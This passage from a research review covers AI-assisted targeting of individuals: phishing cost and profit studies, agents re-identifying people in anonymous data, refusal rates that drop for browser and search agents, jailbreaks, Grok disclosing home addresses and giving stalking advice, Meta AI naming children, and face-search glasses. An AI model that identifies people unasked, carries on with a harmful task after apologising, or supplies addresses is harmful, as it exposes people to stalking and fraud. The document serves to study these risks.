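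*Impact of AI Personalization on Email Clicks and Conversions*, a university thesis from Utrecht, reports a simulated phishing campaign at a professional services firm. Emails tailored to the organisation led more people to complete the requested action than emails tailored to the individual. GPT-4o did no better than its smaller version, so more polished writing seems to have added little in that campaign. Maroni (2026), a university thesis from Milan, found that a personalised email had to get the recipient's name right to stay credible.

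Some people click on phishing emails written without any research about them. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 emails based on AI-written templates to 108 older volunteers, 12 of whom clicked. That is 4.5% of the emails but 11% of the people, because most volunteers got more than one email. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails, which may have made them more careful.

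Almost all the harm from collecting contact details comes from finding facts. A decently written email already gets some clicks, and using facts about the recipient well perhaps doubles that number.

### What each email costs

Search affects the cost of targeted emails much more than it affects clicks. When Heiding and colleagues researched and wrote emails to four people by hand, each took about 34 minutes, including 23 for research and 10 for writing. The AI tool did both for about four cents. About 70% of the labour saved was therefore in finding facts, which a model without tools could not have done.

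Other cost estimates are similar. Kim and colleagues' search agents collected one person's details for about 2 cents and wrote an email for 3 to 4 cents, in 7 to 23 seconds. Czybik and colleagues spent about $120 on 4,010 emails, or 3 cents each. At their click rates, each click cost about 29 cents with the AI and took the human writer about 29 minutes of work. The human wrote better emails but could not practically have written to thousands of people.

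Spear phishing used to be limited to valuable targets because collecting contact details and writing targeted emails took so much work. Czybik and colleagues cite an estimate by the security company Barracuda Networks that spear phishing makes up 0.1% of phishing emails but leads to 66% of data breaches.

#### When an attack pays for itself

Heiding and colleagues calculate that AI can make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. They measured the click rate in their trial, but estimated the income per click at about $3.20. They assumed that a successful attack earns $136, based on industry estimates, and that 2.35% of clicks lead to a payment, which is a typical rate for legitimate online marketing.

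At a click rate of 54%, an email then brings in about $1.72, or $1.58 after running costs and a minute of cheap labour. Building the tool takes 260 hours, valued at $16,120, so an attacker would have to email about 10,200 people to break even. That number would fall to about 2,900 if 7.9% of clicks led to a payment, and rise to about 54,000 if only 0.6% did.

These numbers are very sensitive to the click rate. With Czybik and colleagues' 10.4% instead of 54%, and everything else the same, the attacker would need about 85,000 recipients to break even. But the break-even point falls in proportion to the cost of building the tool, and coding agents have surely made that much cheaper since 2024. If it now costs a tenth as much, the attacker would need about 8,500 recipients. Nobody seems to have measured how many clicks on AI-written phishing emails lead to a loss, so any estimate of the profit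 is speculative.

### Filters and criminal use

Ordinary email filters may not stop these messages. Czybik and colleagues tested their university's commercial filters, which flagged 1 of 3,949 emails. For the main trial, the university deliberately let the emails through, so the click rates do not depend on this result. Filters could still start blocking a real campaign if it reused senders or web addresses.

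AI may do better as a filter. *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of their trial, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97% of phishing emails with no false alarms. But the test included only 18 legitimate emails, so the result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 15%, which would be too high for daily use.

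Czybik and colleagues recommend publishing fewer personal details and limiting what an attacker can do after someone clicks, for example by requiring a second login step. The latter looks more dependable. Removing all public information would leave an attacker with nothing to personalise messages with, but the study's results suggest that shortening a long public profile might not help.

Criminals already use language models, but it is less clear whether they use them to research individual victims. Heiding and Lermen worked with journalists at Reuters, who reported that scam compounds in Southeast Asia force abducted workers to use the models on their targets. Heiding and Lermen also cite OpenAI's statement that it has disrupted more than forty malicious networks that used its models. They do not describe a case in which criminals automated the whole process from research to email. They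 are at least as worried about fluent translation and conversations that build trust over days or weeks. During those conversations, victims may supply the personal facts themselves, so the criminal has less need for a search engine.

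## What agents identify unasked, and what they refuse

In most of the experiments so far, including the re-identifications of Anthropic's interviewees, researchers told an agent to find or name someone and measured how well it did. Many users never ask for this, and some models refuse when asked. The harm a deployed agent causes therefore also depends on whether it identifies people unasked and how often it refuses. A *refusal* means declining on safety, legal or ethical grounds, as opposed to abstaining for lack of evidence.

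### Naming people during ordinary analysis

Ko and colleagues built InferLink to test how often agents identify someone as a by-product of other work. Each case has two invented tables of ten records each. One table identifies its people, the other is anonymous, and exactly one person appears in both. The tables share five columns, of which three describe people only broadly and two hold rarer values that can single someone out.

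The test varies the type of clue, the purpose of the request and what the user already knows. The clues are personal habits, such as how often a customer asks for refunds; times and places, such as visits to a restricted area; or a mixture. One case has three versions that use the same tables. In the first, the user asks an ordinary business question, whether customers who write more reviews also spend more. In the second, the user asks whether any customer appears in both the purchase records and the anonymous reviews. In the third, the user specifies a customer and asks the agent to find that person in the anonymous reviews.

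The table shows how often each model linked the right records, out of 60 cases per request.

| Request | o4-mini | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary analysis | 40% | 13% | 77% |
| Find anyone who is in both tables | 48% | 85% | 92% |
| Find a specified person | 72% | 85% | 98% |

Claude 4.5 made the link unasked in about three quarters of cases. GPT-5 did so in only 8 of 60, but found the match in 51 of 60 when asked. Its low rate on ordinary questions therefore reflects its default behavior rather than a lack of ability, and a different prompt or the next version of the model could change it.

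The 77% is less alarming than it looks because Ko and colleagues designed every ordinary question to require both tables, and it is hard to compare people's reviews with their spending without matching up the people. A human analyst might well match them too. Still, GPT-5 rarely linked anyone and scored 0.87 out of 1 for completing these tasks, compared with 0.97 for Claude 4.5, so most of the work did not depend on linking people.

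The cases are also easy. Real data would include many more people, some of them nearly identical, and might not include a match. The agents had both tables from the start and did not need the web, whereas a deployed agent would often have to fetch the second source itself. InferLink does not test whether an agent would look for one unasked.

Even when the user openly asked for an identification, the three models refused only 19 of 360 requests. GPT-5 had the highest refusal rate, 25%, when the user specified a person and the clues were times and places. Ko and colleagues suspect this combination looks like tracking someone, but did not test the idea. Some requests had a plausible purpose, such as detecting fake reviews, so it isn't obvious that a model should refuse them all.

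#### What a privacy instruction costs

Ko and colleagues then gave the agents a standing instruction not to link anonymous records to people. With this instruction, each model made the link in at most 7% of cases on ordinary questions. When the user specified a person, the rate fell to 2% for GPT-5, 3% for Claude 4.5 and 20% for o4-mini.

The agents also became less useful, and their scores for completing ordinary tasks fell by 0.05 to 0.10. When the user specified a person, GPT-5's score fell from 0.87 to 0.82, while Claude 4.5's fell from 0.99 to 0.45. Ko and colleagues call this over-refusal, which is only partly fair, because the models were instructed to refuse such requests and offer a summary of the data instead. GPT-5 may have offered the summary more often. The smaller drop on ordinary tasks is a better measure of what innocent users would lose.

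The instruction describes the test almost exactly, which pairs an identified dataset with an anonymous one that shares some of its columns. The instruction may work less well on an agent that gathers clues from dozens of web pages.

### The Netflix attack again

Ko and colleagues also repeated a version of Narayanan and Shmatikov's Netflix attack to test whether an agent could do this without a purpose-built algorithm. They picked 1,000 subscribers at random, gave the agent a few of one subscriber's ratings with errors added, and asked it which of the 1,000 records the ratings came from. The agent could run code but not search the web.

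Given only two ratings, GPT-5 picked the right record 79.2% of the time, compared with 56.0% for the classical method and 53.3% for Claude 4.5, whose results varied widely from one sample of subscribers to the next. With eight ratings, every method picked the right record between 97% and 99% of the time.

The comparison with 56.0% slightly overstates GPT-5's advantage. The researchers had shifted the dates by up to 21 days, but the version of the algorithm that scored 56.0% tolerates shifts of only 14 days. With a tolerance of 21 days, the algorithm scored 60.2%. The original algorithm also abstains on near-ties, and Ko and colleagues do not report how often each method picked a wrong record, so some of the remaining gap may come from GPT-5 guessing more often.

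Picking one record out of 1,000 also takes about 9 fewer bits of information than picking one out of Netflix's 480,000, so these scores are weak evidence of how well an attack on the full dataset would work. The more important change is that the attack takes less expertise, since GPT-5 worked from plain-language instructions.

### Refusals in chat and in a browser

Refusals to help target people matter most when a model has tools, because a chatbot without them usually couldn't supply a stranger's address anyway. Yet early tests of refusals mostly used chat without tools.

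*Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau et al., 2025) introduced BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful requests, each written in one form for a chatbot and another for an agent that operates a web browser. GPT-4o attempted 12% of them in chat and 74% as a browser agent. Agents built on the other seven models attempted between 10% and 67%, and Llama 3.1 and Claude 3 Opus had the smallest increases over chat. Known ways of getting past refusals in chat also worked on the agents, and together raised GPT-4o's rate to 100%. The browser version of a request often adds details such as a recipient, but that seems unlikely to explain a sixfold increase.

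*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) found a smaller gap. Its benchmark gives an agent imitation tools and 110 basic tasks in areas such as fraud and harassment. The researchers also wrote similar requests that needed only a chat reply. GPT-4o refused 50.0% of the agent tasks and 72.7% of the chat requests, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 88.6% and 95.5%.

These percentages are consistent with a sample of 44 tasks, although the paper mentions 76. If the sample was 44, GPT-4o refused ten more requests in chat, which is probably a real difference. Each of the three Claude models tested refused only three more, which could be due to chance for any single model.

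According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), the web agent in *Why are web AI agents more vulnerable than standalone LLMs?* (Chiang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) did not refuse 46.6% of malicious tasks, while the same model refused all of them when it ran without the agent.

#### What counts as a refusal

Some agents tested in BrowserART apologised, said they could not help, and then carried on with the task. Kumar and colleagues therefore judged the agents by their actions. A test that looked only for apologies would have overstated their safety.

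AgentHarm counts a task as refused if the agent declines at any point, even after several tool calls, and *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) uses the same rule. An agent that finds someone's address and then declines to write a threatening message would count as having refused, even though the attacker now has the address. AgentHarm's separate harm score can give partial credit for completed steps, so it is a better measure of targeting than the refusal rate.

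### Refusals when a model can search

In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) gave five models access to Wikipedia or the web, a simpler change than turning a chatbot into an agent that clicks and types. One of their tests used tasks from *SafeArena* (2025), a benchmark of harmful tasks for web agents. The table shows the share of tasks each model refused. In the last column, the agent also had a reminder to consider safety before searching and answering.

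| Model | No search | Web search | Web search and reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 90% | 67% | 65% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 82% | 62% | 79% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 88% | 61% | 79% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 57% | 55% |
| GPT-4o mini | 75% | 57% | 73% |

Every model refused less often with search. The margins of error are 6 to 12 points, so the individual figures are rough, but the direction is clear. Yu and colleagues conclude that reminders fail to prevent the decline. That is right about Qwen and Mistral but too pessimistic about GPT-4o mini, whose refusal rate nearly returned to its original level with reminders.

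Most of these models are small enough to run on a laptop, and small models may have weaker safety training. Yu and colleagues found that larger versions of Gemma were generally safer but still became less safe as agents. Model size also does not reliably predict refusals. In SafeArena's own tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 57.6% of the harmful tasks, while Qwen-2-VL-72B, a much larger model than those in the table, rarely refused.

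In the small phishing and impersonation experiments described earlier, Kim and colleagues found that some refusals disappeared when models could use search. Without tools, all three models refused to write emails asking for money or login details. With search, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote them in most of the settings tested, but Gemini 1.5 Flash still refused to write any. The researchers also asked for posts giving investment advice in the names of ten prominent technology figures. Without tools, Claude refused 60% of the time and Gemini 20%, but with search both wrote the posts.

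*Deep Research Agents Brings Deeper Harm* (2025) found that agents that search repeatedly and write long reports gave more harmful answers to a standard set of prompts than the models they were built on. In one example, the model alone refused and offered psychological support, while the agent wrote a detailed report.

### How much of the effect comes from the tool

A search gives the model new text, has it act on the request, and may supply facts it did not know. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) separated some of these effects. It tested eight small and mid-sized open models on 320 harmful requests, with saved copies of real web pages. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

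| What the model received | Average harmfulness |
|---|---|
| The request alone | 1.80 |
| An irrelevant page, which it fetched | 1.72 |
| A relevant page, already in the prompt | 2.47 |
| A relevant page, which it fetched before seeing the harmful request | 2.44 |
| A relevant page, which it fetched after seeing the harmful request | 2.66 |

Fetching a relevant page in response to the request raised the average score by 0.86, and the share of answers scoring 3 or more rose from 28.7% to 47.1%. Putting the page directly in the prompt raised the average by 0.67, so a user could get more than three quarters of the first increase without a tool, by pasting in the text.

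Even pages that warned against the harmful behaviour raised the average, to 2.25. The harmful details in the answers were often not on the page, so they must have come from the model's training. When Nawal and colleagues masked the topic-specific words, the models went back to refusing, so the page seems to have prompted the models to use what they already knew. In targeting, the model often needs the tool to supply the facts, so a drop in refusals could do more damage than these scores suggest. However, few of the requests in any of these tests involve finding a person.

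The effect was much smaller on some commercial models. Pages with warnings raised the average score by less than 0.1 for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, which refused almost everything when they had no page, and by 0.39 and 0.61 for two versions of Gemini. Good safety training can evidently still work when a model is given a web page, at least in a test like this. None of these comparisons includes the strongest models of late 2026, so the size of the gap between chat and agents today is unclear.

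The main experiment also told the models which page to fetch. When Nawal and colleagues gave models only a harmful request and let them decide whether to use the tool, 6 of 11 used it on at least 26.7% of the requests. These effects don't arise when a model refuses before searching.

### Why agents refuse less

An agent's prompt fills up with web pages and records of its earlier actions, but length alone does not explain much. Kumar and colleagues put a Wikipedia page of about 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in front of their chat requests, and only Gemini 1.5 became noticeably more compliant. Nawal and colleagues' irrelevant pages also had no harmful effect. Neither experiment included a long record of the agent's own actions, which might matter more than someone else's text.

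Being able to call tools does not by itself make the chatbots much less cautious either. They remained about as cautious as before when Kumar and colleagues gave them imitation tools, such as one for sending email. How a model uses a tool seems to matter somewhat more. In Nawal and colleagues' experiment, answers were more harmful when the model fetched a page after seeing the harmful request than when it had fetched the same page earlier. The researchers think a model is less likely to refuse a request once it has begun to act on it. Adding an unrelated exchange before the request reduced harmfulness only about a third as much as fetching early did, so the extra turn does not explain the result. However, the difference between fetching early and late was modest, averaging 0.22 points, and it went the other way for DeepSeek-V3.

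Agents may also refuse less because a harmful task can consist of steps that are each harmless. Kumar and colleagues point out that each click in a harmful browser task is usually harmless. Comparing two columns in InferLink also looks harmless, and no model refused to do it. This explanation is plausible but untested, because none of these studies varied only the number of steps in the same harmful task.

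Nawal and colleagues found that moving the fetch into a separate, innocent step made the answers less harmful. But their users still stated the harmful request openly at the end, so the result doesn't cover users who never state it, which is the harder case for targeting. Someone could ask an agent for a person's employer, then their usual gym, then the gym's opening hours, and each question would look ordinary.

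Models may refuse a request in one setting and carry it out in another because companies did most of their safety training on chat. This is the most common explanation, and both Kumar and colleagues and Andriushchenko and colleagues suggest it, but neither group tested it by training a model on agent tasks to see whether the difference went away. Yu and colleagues make a related guess that instructions to search and then answer lead the model to treat the request as research and give less weight to safety.

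*SafeSearch* (2025) trained a small search agent to be both safe and useful. Such training could make an agent refuse too often, so the researchers tested the agent on 300 prompts from a test of excessive refusal. It refused fewer than 15% of them, while a version trained without a reward for helpfulness refused more than twice as often.

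## Assistants and camera glasses in public use

In the refusal experiments, researchers chose the tools and wrote the requests, but with a public chatbot, the company has already connected the model to search and decided what it may answer. Much of the evidence on how these products handle questions about private people comes from journalists and people who found their own details in an answer.

### Grok and home addresses

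In late November 2025, a well-known sports media founder posted a photo of his vandalised front lawn on the social network X. The photo showed an unusual mailbox but no address. A user who liked the mailbox asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, where it was, and Grok publicly replied with a street address. *Grok Appears to Have Doxxed Dave Portnoy’s Home Address* (Wilkins) reports that the reply had over 1.3 million views and was still online at publication. Street imagery of the address seemed to show the same yard.

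Grok may have relied little on the photo, although this case resembles the photo-locating tests. The founder had written that it was his home, and newspapers had covered his purchase of it, so Grok could have looked him up by name.

Futurism, a technology news site, then tested the free web version of Grok with the names of 33 people who are not public figures. The table shows the results that Dupré reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*.

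| What Grok returned | Names |
|---|---|
| Correct, current home address | 10 |
| Correct but outdated address | 7 |
| Correct work address | 4 |
| Details of other people | 12 |
| Refusal | 1 |

The rows add up to 34, so at least one name is counted twice. Grok found a current home address for 30% of the names, and the margin of error gives a range of about 17% to 47%. Futurism doesn't explain in the article how it chose the names, so the rate for the general public could be well outside that range.

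The 12 wrong answers are harmful too. Grok often listed several people with similar names, along with their supposed home addresses, and prompted the user for more information to narrow the search. Anyone on such a list could get a visit from someone looking for another person with a similar name. Grok also gave phone numbers, email addresses and the names of relatives, including children, when the user had requested only an address.

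Sherman (2026), in *Dear Chatbots*, points out that Futurism's screenshots show a data broker, a company that collects and sells personal data, as the source of at least some of the addresses. Web search presumably fetched the broker's records, and the model picked out a person and combined the record with other pages. Dupré found Grok remarkably efficient at this, and broker sites are cluttered and hard to use. But the test did not include a person searching for the same 33 names by hand, so it can't show how much Grok added.

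ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all declined similarly simple requests from Futurism, citing privacy. They can also search the web, so the difference probably had more to do with what each company allows than with what its model can do.

In January 2026, Sherman made a general request that named nobody, and the same three chatbots and Meta AI refused it. When asked where else to look, ChatGPT described kinds of sources, while Gemini named people-search services. Sherman concedes that an ordinary search engine would find the same services, but thinks that clear instructions from a chatbot reduce the effort further. Chatbots also do not always refuse. In Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (2026), a reporter got his own address and phone number from ChatGPT, although both were out of date.

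xAI did not answer Futurism's request for comment. Its terms of service already prohibited using Grok to violate someone's privacy, but the document describing the model's safeguards did not list requests for personal information among those its filters should reject.

### Phone numbers that reach the wrong person

In March 2026, a stranger messaged a software developer in Israel on WhatsApp to ask for help with a payment app. Gemini had given the stranger the developer's private number as the app's customer service line. Eileen Guo reported the case in MIT Technology Review, and Monitor reprinted her report in Slovenian as *Klepetalniki razkrivajo zasebne telefonske številke*.

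The app's company told Guo that it offers no support on WhatsApp, so any WhatsApp number would have been wrong. When the developer asked Gemini the same question, it gave him another person's number. Guo also asked and got the number of a credit card company that works with the app.

The developer then searched for his own number and found that someone had posted it on a local question-and-answer site in 2015. Gemini may have memorised it in training or found the old page by searching. Experts told Guo that training data is the most likely cause of such leaks, but that the exact mechanism is hard to establish. Deleting the page would help the developer only if Gemini had found the number by searching.

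Gemini sometimes gives out the correct phone number, which can be worse than giving out a wrong one. Guo also reported that a doctoral student at the University of Washington got Gemini to reveal a colleague's private number in April. According to the University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People’s Real Phone Numbers* (2026), students there are researching how people can use chatbots to find personal information.

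#### One number for many businesses

A Spanish engineer received at least eight misdirected calls and messages between August and October 2026, according to Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number*, which summarises a report in the newspaper El País. One person demanded a refund from an online pharmacy and another wanted a used bicycle. Gemini Flash, a faster version of Google's model, had given out the number in most of the cases that could be traced, and ChatGPT had done so in one.

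Google told El País that the model may have hallucinated, or made up, the number. An ordinary Google search for the number found nothing, which is consistent with that explanation. But chance alone can't explain the repetition, because Spain has roughly 100 million possible mobile numbers, and a model that picked evenly among them would almost never give the same one to several unrelated customers.

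Something must make this number more likely to come up than others. A business may have used it before the engineer got it in 2021, and web pages listing it may have ended up in the training data. A researcher suggested another possibility to El País, that models do not generate all digits equally often, so certain sequences keep coming up even if no business ever used them.

In either case the number probably came from the model itself, and checking the pharmacy's website would have caught the mistake. A search tool could reduce the harm here, if the model used it and relied on the result. The mistake was a nuisance to the engineer, but it also harmed people who messaged him. One woman unknowingly told him about an intimate medical treatment she was considering, and such messages can arrive with the sender's name and photograph.

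#### How common this is

These incidents can't show how often chatbots give out private numbers, because nobody has counted the answers that caused no trouble. The eight contacts are also only a minimum count of how often the engineer's number was given out, since some people who receive a wrong number never use it.

For *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*, the marketing agency Seer Interactive ran 178 questions about companies' phone numbers through seven AI search products. A wrong number may belong to another business or to nobody, so the 36% figure doesn't measure how often private people get misdirected calls.

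Complaints are also a poor measure of how often each assistant leaks personal data, because a product with more users will attract more complaints even if it leaks no more often. DeleteMe, which removes its customers' personal data from the internet, told Guo that customer queries about generative AI had risen by 400% in seven months, to a few thousand. ChatGPT accounted for 55% of the concerns, Gemini for 20% and Claude for 15%. DeleteMe has a commercial interest in the subject.

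Publicly known cases probably overrepresent errors. People whose number a chatbot gives out by mistake find out when a stranger rings, but someone whose real address it gives to a stalker may never learn where the stalker got it. Grok's disclosure of correct home addresses came to light because journalists went looking for it.

### Questions that Meta AI suggested

Ko and colleagues found that some models link records to people during ordinary analysis. In September 2026, Meta's assistant went further and itself proposed making an identification.

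*Mother Horrified When Meta's AI Scours Instagram and Facebook for Invasive Information* (Dupré, 2026) describes a mother in Utah who posted a video of herself and one of her young daughters singing in a car. The child's face was visible, but the mother did not say her name in the video and said she had not published her children's names in earlier posts on the account. Meta AI suggested a question beside the video on Facebook, asking who the child was. When the mother tapped it, the answer named both that daughter and her sister. Further suggestions led to the girls' ages, which the assistant worked out from birthday posts and birth announcements.

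The information seems to have come largely from relatives, including a grandmother who had shared a newborn picture years before. The assistant could have found it without recognising a face, because the mother's account identified the family and her relatives' posts identified the children. The model connected the posts using its access to Meta's own platforms, whereas Grok used web search.

How serious this is depends on who else could have received the answer. If the assistant drew only on posts the mother could already see, it revealed nothing secret to her, and the main harm was that it alarmed her. If a stranger watching the video could get the same suggestion and answer, Meta AI would have given that stranger the names and ages of two children.

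Testing whether the model refuses to identify children would cover only part of this problem, because a feature of the product suggested the question. A user who would never have thought to ask it could do so with one tap.

### Requests from stalkers

Days after the address test, Futurism asked Grok for advice on stalking. Dupré reports that Grok supplied detailed plans and, for a real celebrity, links to maps of hotels where the user might approach that person. The links added specific places to general advice, but they weren't evidence that the celebrity was staying at any of them.

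The October 2026 headline *AI chatbots are falling prey to manipulative prompts* (Mehrotra, 2026) suggests a wider problem, but it apparently rests on older research that had a different purpose. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues, 2026) studied how well four chatbots advise people whose partners use technology to spy on or harass them. They were GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Ruth and Aimee, two services for abuse victims built on Claude and GPT respectively. The results are weak evidence about the models people were using by October.

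The researchers assembled 193 questions from published studies and online forums. They judged that 54 of these might have come from abusers, such as a question about spyware that works on a particular phone. All four chatbots gave potentially harmful help, and Ruth and Aimee answered two thirds of the suspicious questions. For every system except GPT-4o, however, the researchers checked only 49 responses by hand, including six to suspicious questions. The two-thirds figure may therefore mean four out of six, which is compatible with a true rate between about 22% and 96%.

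The standard prompt for GPT-4o also introduced each question as coming from a victim of abuse who wanted technical help, which makes a question about spyware look much more like self-defence. A stalker could falsely claim to be a victim, so the result is still worrying, but it doesn't show how the chatbots would treat someone who openly planned to stalk a partner.

Prakash and colleagues tested the risk that a model would give advice about surveillance methods, which it can do from its training alone. They do not describe a search tool. Many abusers already know where their partner lives, so an assistant's ability to find addresses adds nothing for them.

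The study has much stronger evidence of harm to victims. Experts rated 54% of GPT-4o's answers to genuine questions unsafe, the lowest share among the four systems, and 74% of Aimee's. The unsafe answers usually failed to warn that changing a password or removing tracking software may alert the abuser, who may then become more violent or delete evidence. The services designed for victims were no safer than the general models.

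### Locating photos with o3

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and within days people were posting its guesses about where they had taken photos of menus, streets and themselves. TechCrunch reported on the trend that month and compared o3 with GPT-4o, which could not crop or zoom in on pictures while reasoning.

GPT-4o often reached the same correct answer as o3, and sooner. In one test, only o3 recognised a New York bar from a mounted rhino head in a dark room, while GPT-4o guessed a pub in Britain. On other photos, o3 gave a wrong answer or never settled on one. Much of the ability to identify places like these seems to come from the model's training, with zoom and search helping on some pictures.

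TechCrunch pointed out that someone could take a screenshot of a stranger's post and ask o3 where the stranger was, but it did not describe a case of anyone using o3 to find a victim. The viral posts, like the bloggers' tests of Opus 4.7, don't give a success rate.

OpenAI replied that identifying locations has good uses, such as emergency response. It said it trains its models to refuse requests for private information, has safeguards against identifying private people in images, and acts against abuse. These measures do not rule out a model locating a photo without naming anyone. When Luo and colleagues tested o3 on street views of homes, it did not refuse any of them.

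### Glasses that name strangers

Camera glasses let the wearer start a search from a stranger's face. In autumn 2024, two Harvard students demonstrated a system called I-XRAY, which 404 Media reported on that October. In the students' video, they greet strangers as if they had met before, using details the system has just found.

The system combined four parts. Meta's Ray-Ban glasses streamed video to a computer. A commercial face search engine looked for other pictures of the same face on the web. A language model read the pages where those pictures appeared and extracted a likely name and other facts. A database built from public records then supplied details such as a home address.

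The face search identified the people in the video. A language model shown only the video could not have named an ordinary passer-by, and the records database could not return anything without a name. The model read untidy web pages and passed along the right details, which a person could also do, but more slowly. The students credited recent language models with making the whole process automatic.

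A demonstration video can't show how often the system is wrong. Face search engines can return someone who only looks like the person in view, and the later steps would then attach the lookalike's name and address to that person. The result would look as complete as a correct one.

The students kept their code private and explained how people could remove themselves from the databases. Meta said its glasses had no face recognition and that the same software would work with pictures from any phone or camera. That is true, but most people notice a phone pointed at them sooner than they notice camera glasses, even though Meta's glasses show a small light while recording.

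Meta itself has since considered adding face recognition to its glasses. The company closed Facebook's face recognition system in 2021 and deleted the face data of more than a billion people. In February 2026, the New York Times reported that Meta was planning a glasses feature, known internally as "Name Tag", that would identify people through its AI assistant. The options included recognising the wearer's existing contacts and strangers with public accounts on services such as Instagram. Meta told the newspaper that it was still weighing its options.

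If the glasses recognised only contacts, wearers would learn little that they couldn't already find in their friend lists. Recognising strangers with public accounts would be much closer to what I-XRAY did, except that Meta would control the glasses, the assistant and the collection of named photos. The students had needed a separate face search company, which people could ask to remove their faces.

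## What uplift trials compare, and what they leave out

Unlike an uplift trial, Futurism's test of Grok did not compare the model with people searching by hand. *Uplift* is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with what they would otherwise use. In the usual trial, researchers randomly assign people to two groups and give both the same task. One group can use only the internet, and the other can also use a model.

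The difference between the groups measures how much the model adds beyond what the tools provide. A tool ablation, such as Wen and Li's test with and without search, instead measures how much the tools improve the model's performance. The two are easily confused, partly because "uplift" has no settled meaning. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research institute RAND uses the word for any gain in human performance from AI, while OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another, with no people involved.

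### Two experiments, four groups

Suppose researchers have people try to name the authors of anonymous blogs, and get these (invented) success rates:

| | Without search tools | With search tools |
|---|---|---|
| Without a model | 5% | 20% |
| With a model | 15% | 60% |

An uplift trial compares the two figures on the right and finds that the model adds 40 points. A tool ablation compares the two figures in the bottom row and finds that search adds 45 points. These gains sum to 85 points, but adding both the model and search raises success by only 55. Search alone adds 15 points and the model alone adds 10. The other 30 come from using them together, an effect statisticians call an *interaction*, and each experiment's result includes all 30.

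This matters for deciding who is responsible. The search company could truthfully say its product adds only 15 points, and the model's developer could say the same of its own 10, but neither figure includes the 30 points that appear when someone uses both.

Researchers need a group with neither search nor the model to calculate the interaction exactly. With only the other three groups, they know it is 25 points (60 − 20 − 15) plus whatever the missing group would have scored. If that group would have done no better than people with only the model, the interaction is between 25 and 40 points. Someone with neither tool will almost never identify a stranger, so three groups may be nearly enough for trials of targeting.

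The interaction also depends on whether researchers measure it in ratios or percentage points. In this example, search multiplies the success rate by four and the model multiplies it by three. The success rate with both is 60%, which equals 5% × 4 × 3, so there is no interaction in ratios. Percentage points are the better measure of harm here because they translate directly into numbers of people. Out of 100 bloggers, the combination exposes 30 more than adding the separate effects would predict.

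The full design needs many participants, because measuring an interaction as precisely as a difference between two groups takes roughly four times as many people in total. With 100 people in each of the four groups, the margin of error on the 30 points would be about plus or minus 15 points.

The bottom right cell of the table can also describe two different setups. In an uplift trial, the person may do the searching and paste the results into a chatbot, while in a tool ablation the model does the searching. The two setups could have quite different success rates, so researchers can't fill in the table by taking two numbers from each kind of experiment.

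An early trial, *ChatGPT vs. Google* (2023), randomly assigned 95 people to do search tasks with either an imitation of ChatGPT or an imitation of Google Search. In the invented example, this design would compare 15% with 20%. The model would look slightly worse than the search engine, and the trial would not measure the 60%.

### Trials in biology

The best-known uplift trials test whether models help people with dangerous biology. Two came out in January 2024 and are now mainly of historical interest. In one, a RAND exercise reported in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), teams planned an attack. According to Walsh (2024) in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, all 15 teams of three had internet access, and eight also had a chatbot. RAND reported no measurable change in risk. Walsh also quotes a stronger claim, that the models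 "do not increase the risk", and thinks it may be an overstatement because the teams only wrote plans. A comparison this small could also easily miss a real effect.

The second trial, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), tested biology experts and students. It found that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift", which was too small to be conclusive.

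*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger trial in a real laboratory. For eight weeks in 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on a series of tasks. All had internet access, and 77 also had the leading models of the time. Four of those 77 completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without models (6.6%).

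This is weaker evidence against uplift than it looks. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few people finished that the trial had about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result is compatible with models cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. Models also seemed to help with parts of the work, because people who had them were more likely to complete 21 of the 22 individual steps the researchers tracked.

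*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much clearer result for work done entirely on a computer. The study tested 57 novices on eight sets of problems. Accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and over 17% with models as well. The paper reports this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is apparently an odds ratio, and accuracy itself was about three and a half times as high. Only the 47 people who did the coding tasks were randomly assigned to a group. The other ten alternated between working with and without models.

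The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) takes the computer-based result as a sign that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. If so, the laboratory trial is a poor guide to targeting, because finding someone's address takes no manual skill.

#### Whether the models could search

Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave participants several models. One of them, Gemini Deep Research, searches the web and writes reports, and participants could use it only once an hour. The trial therefore measured the combined effect of adding a model and an automated searcher to internet access, and can't separate the two. The laboratory trial varied only access to the models, so it can't show whether their advice came from training or from search.

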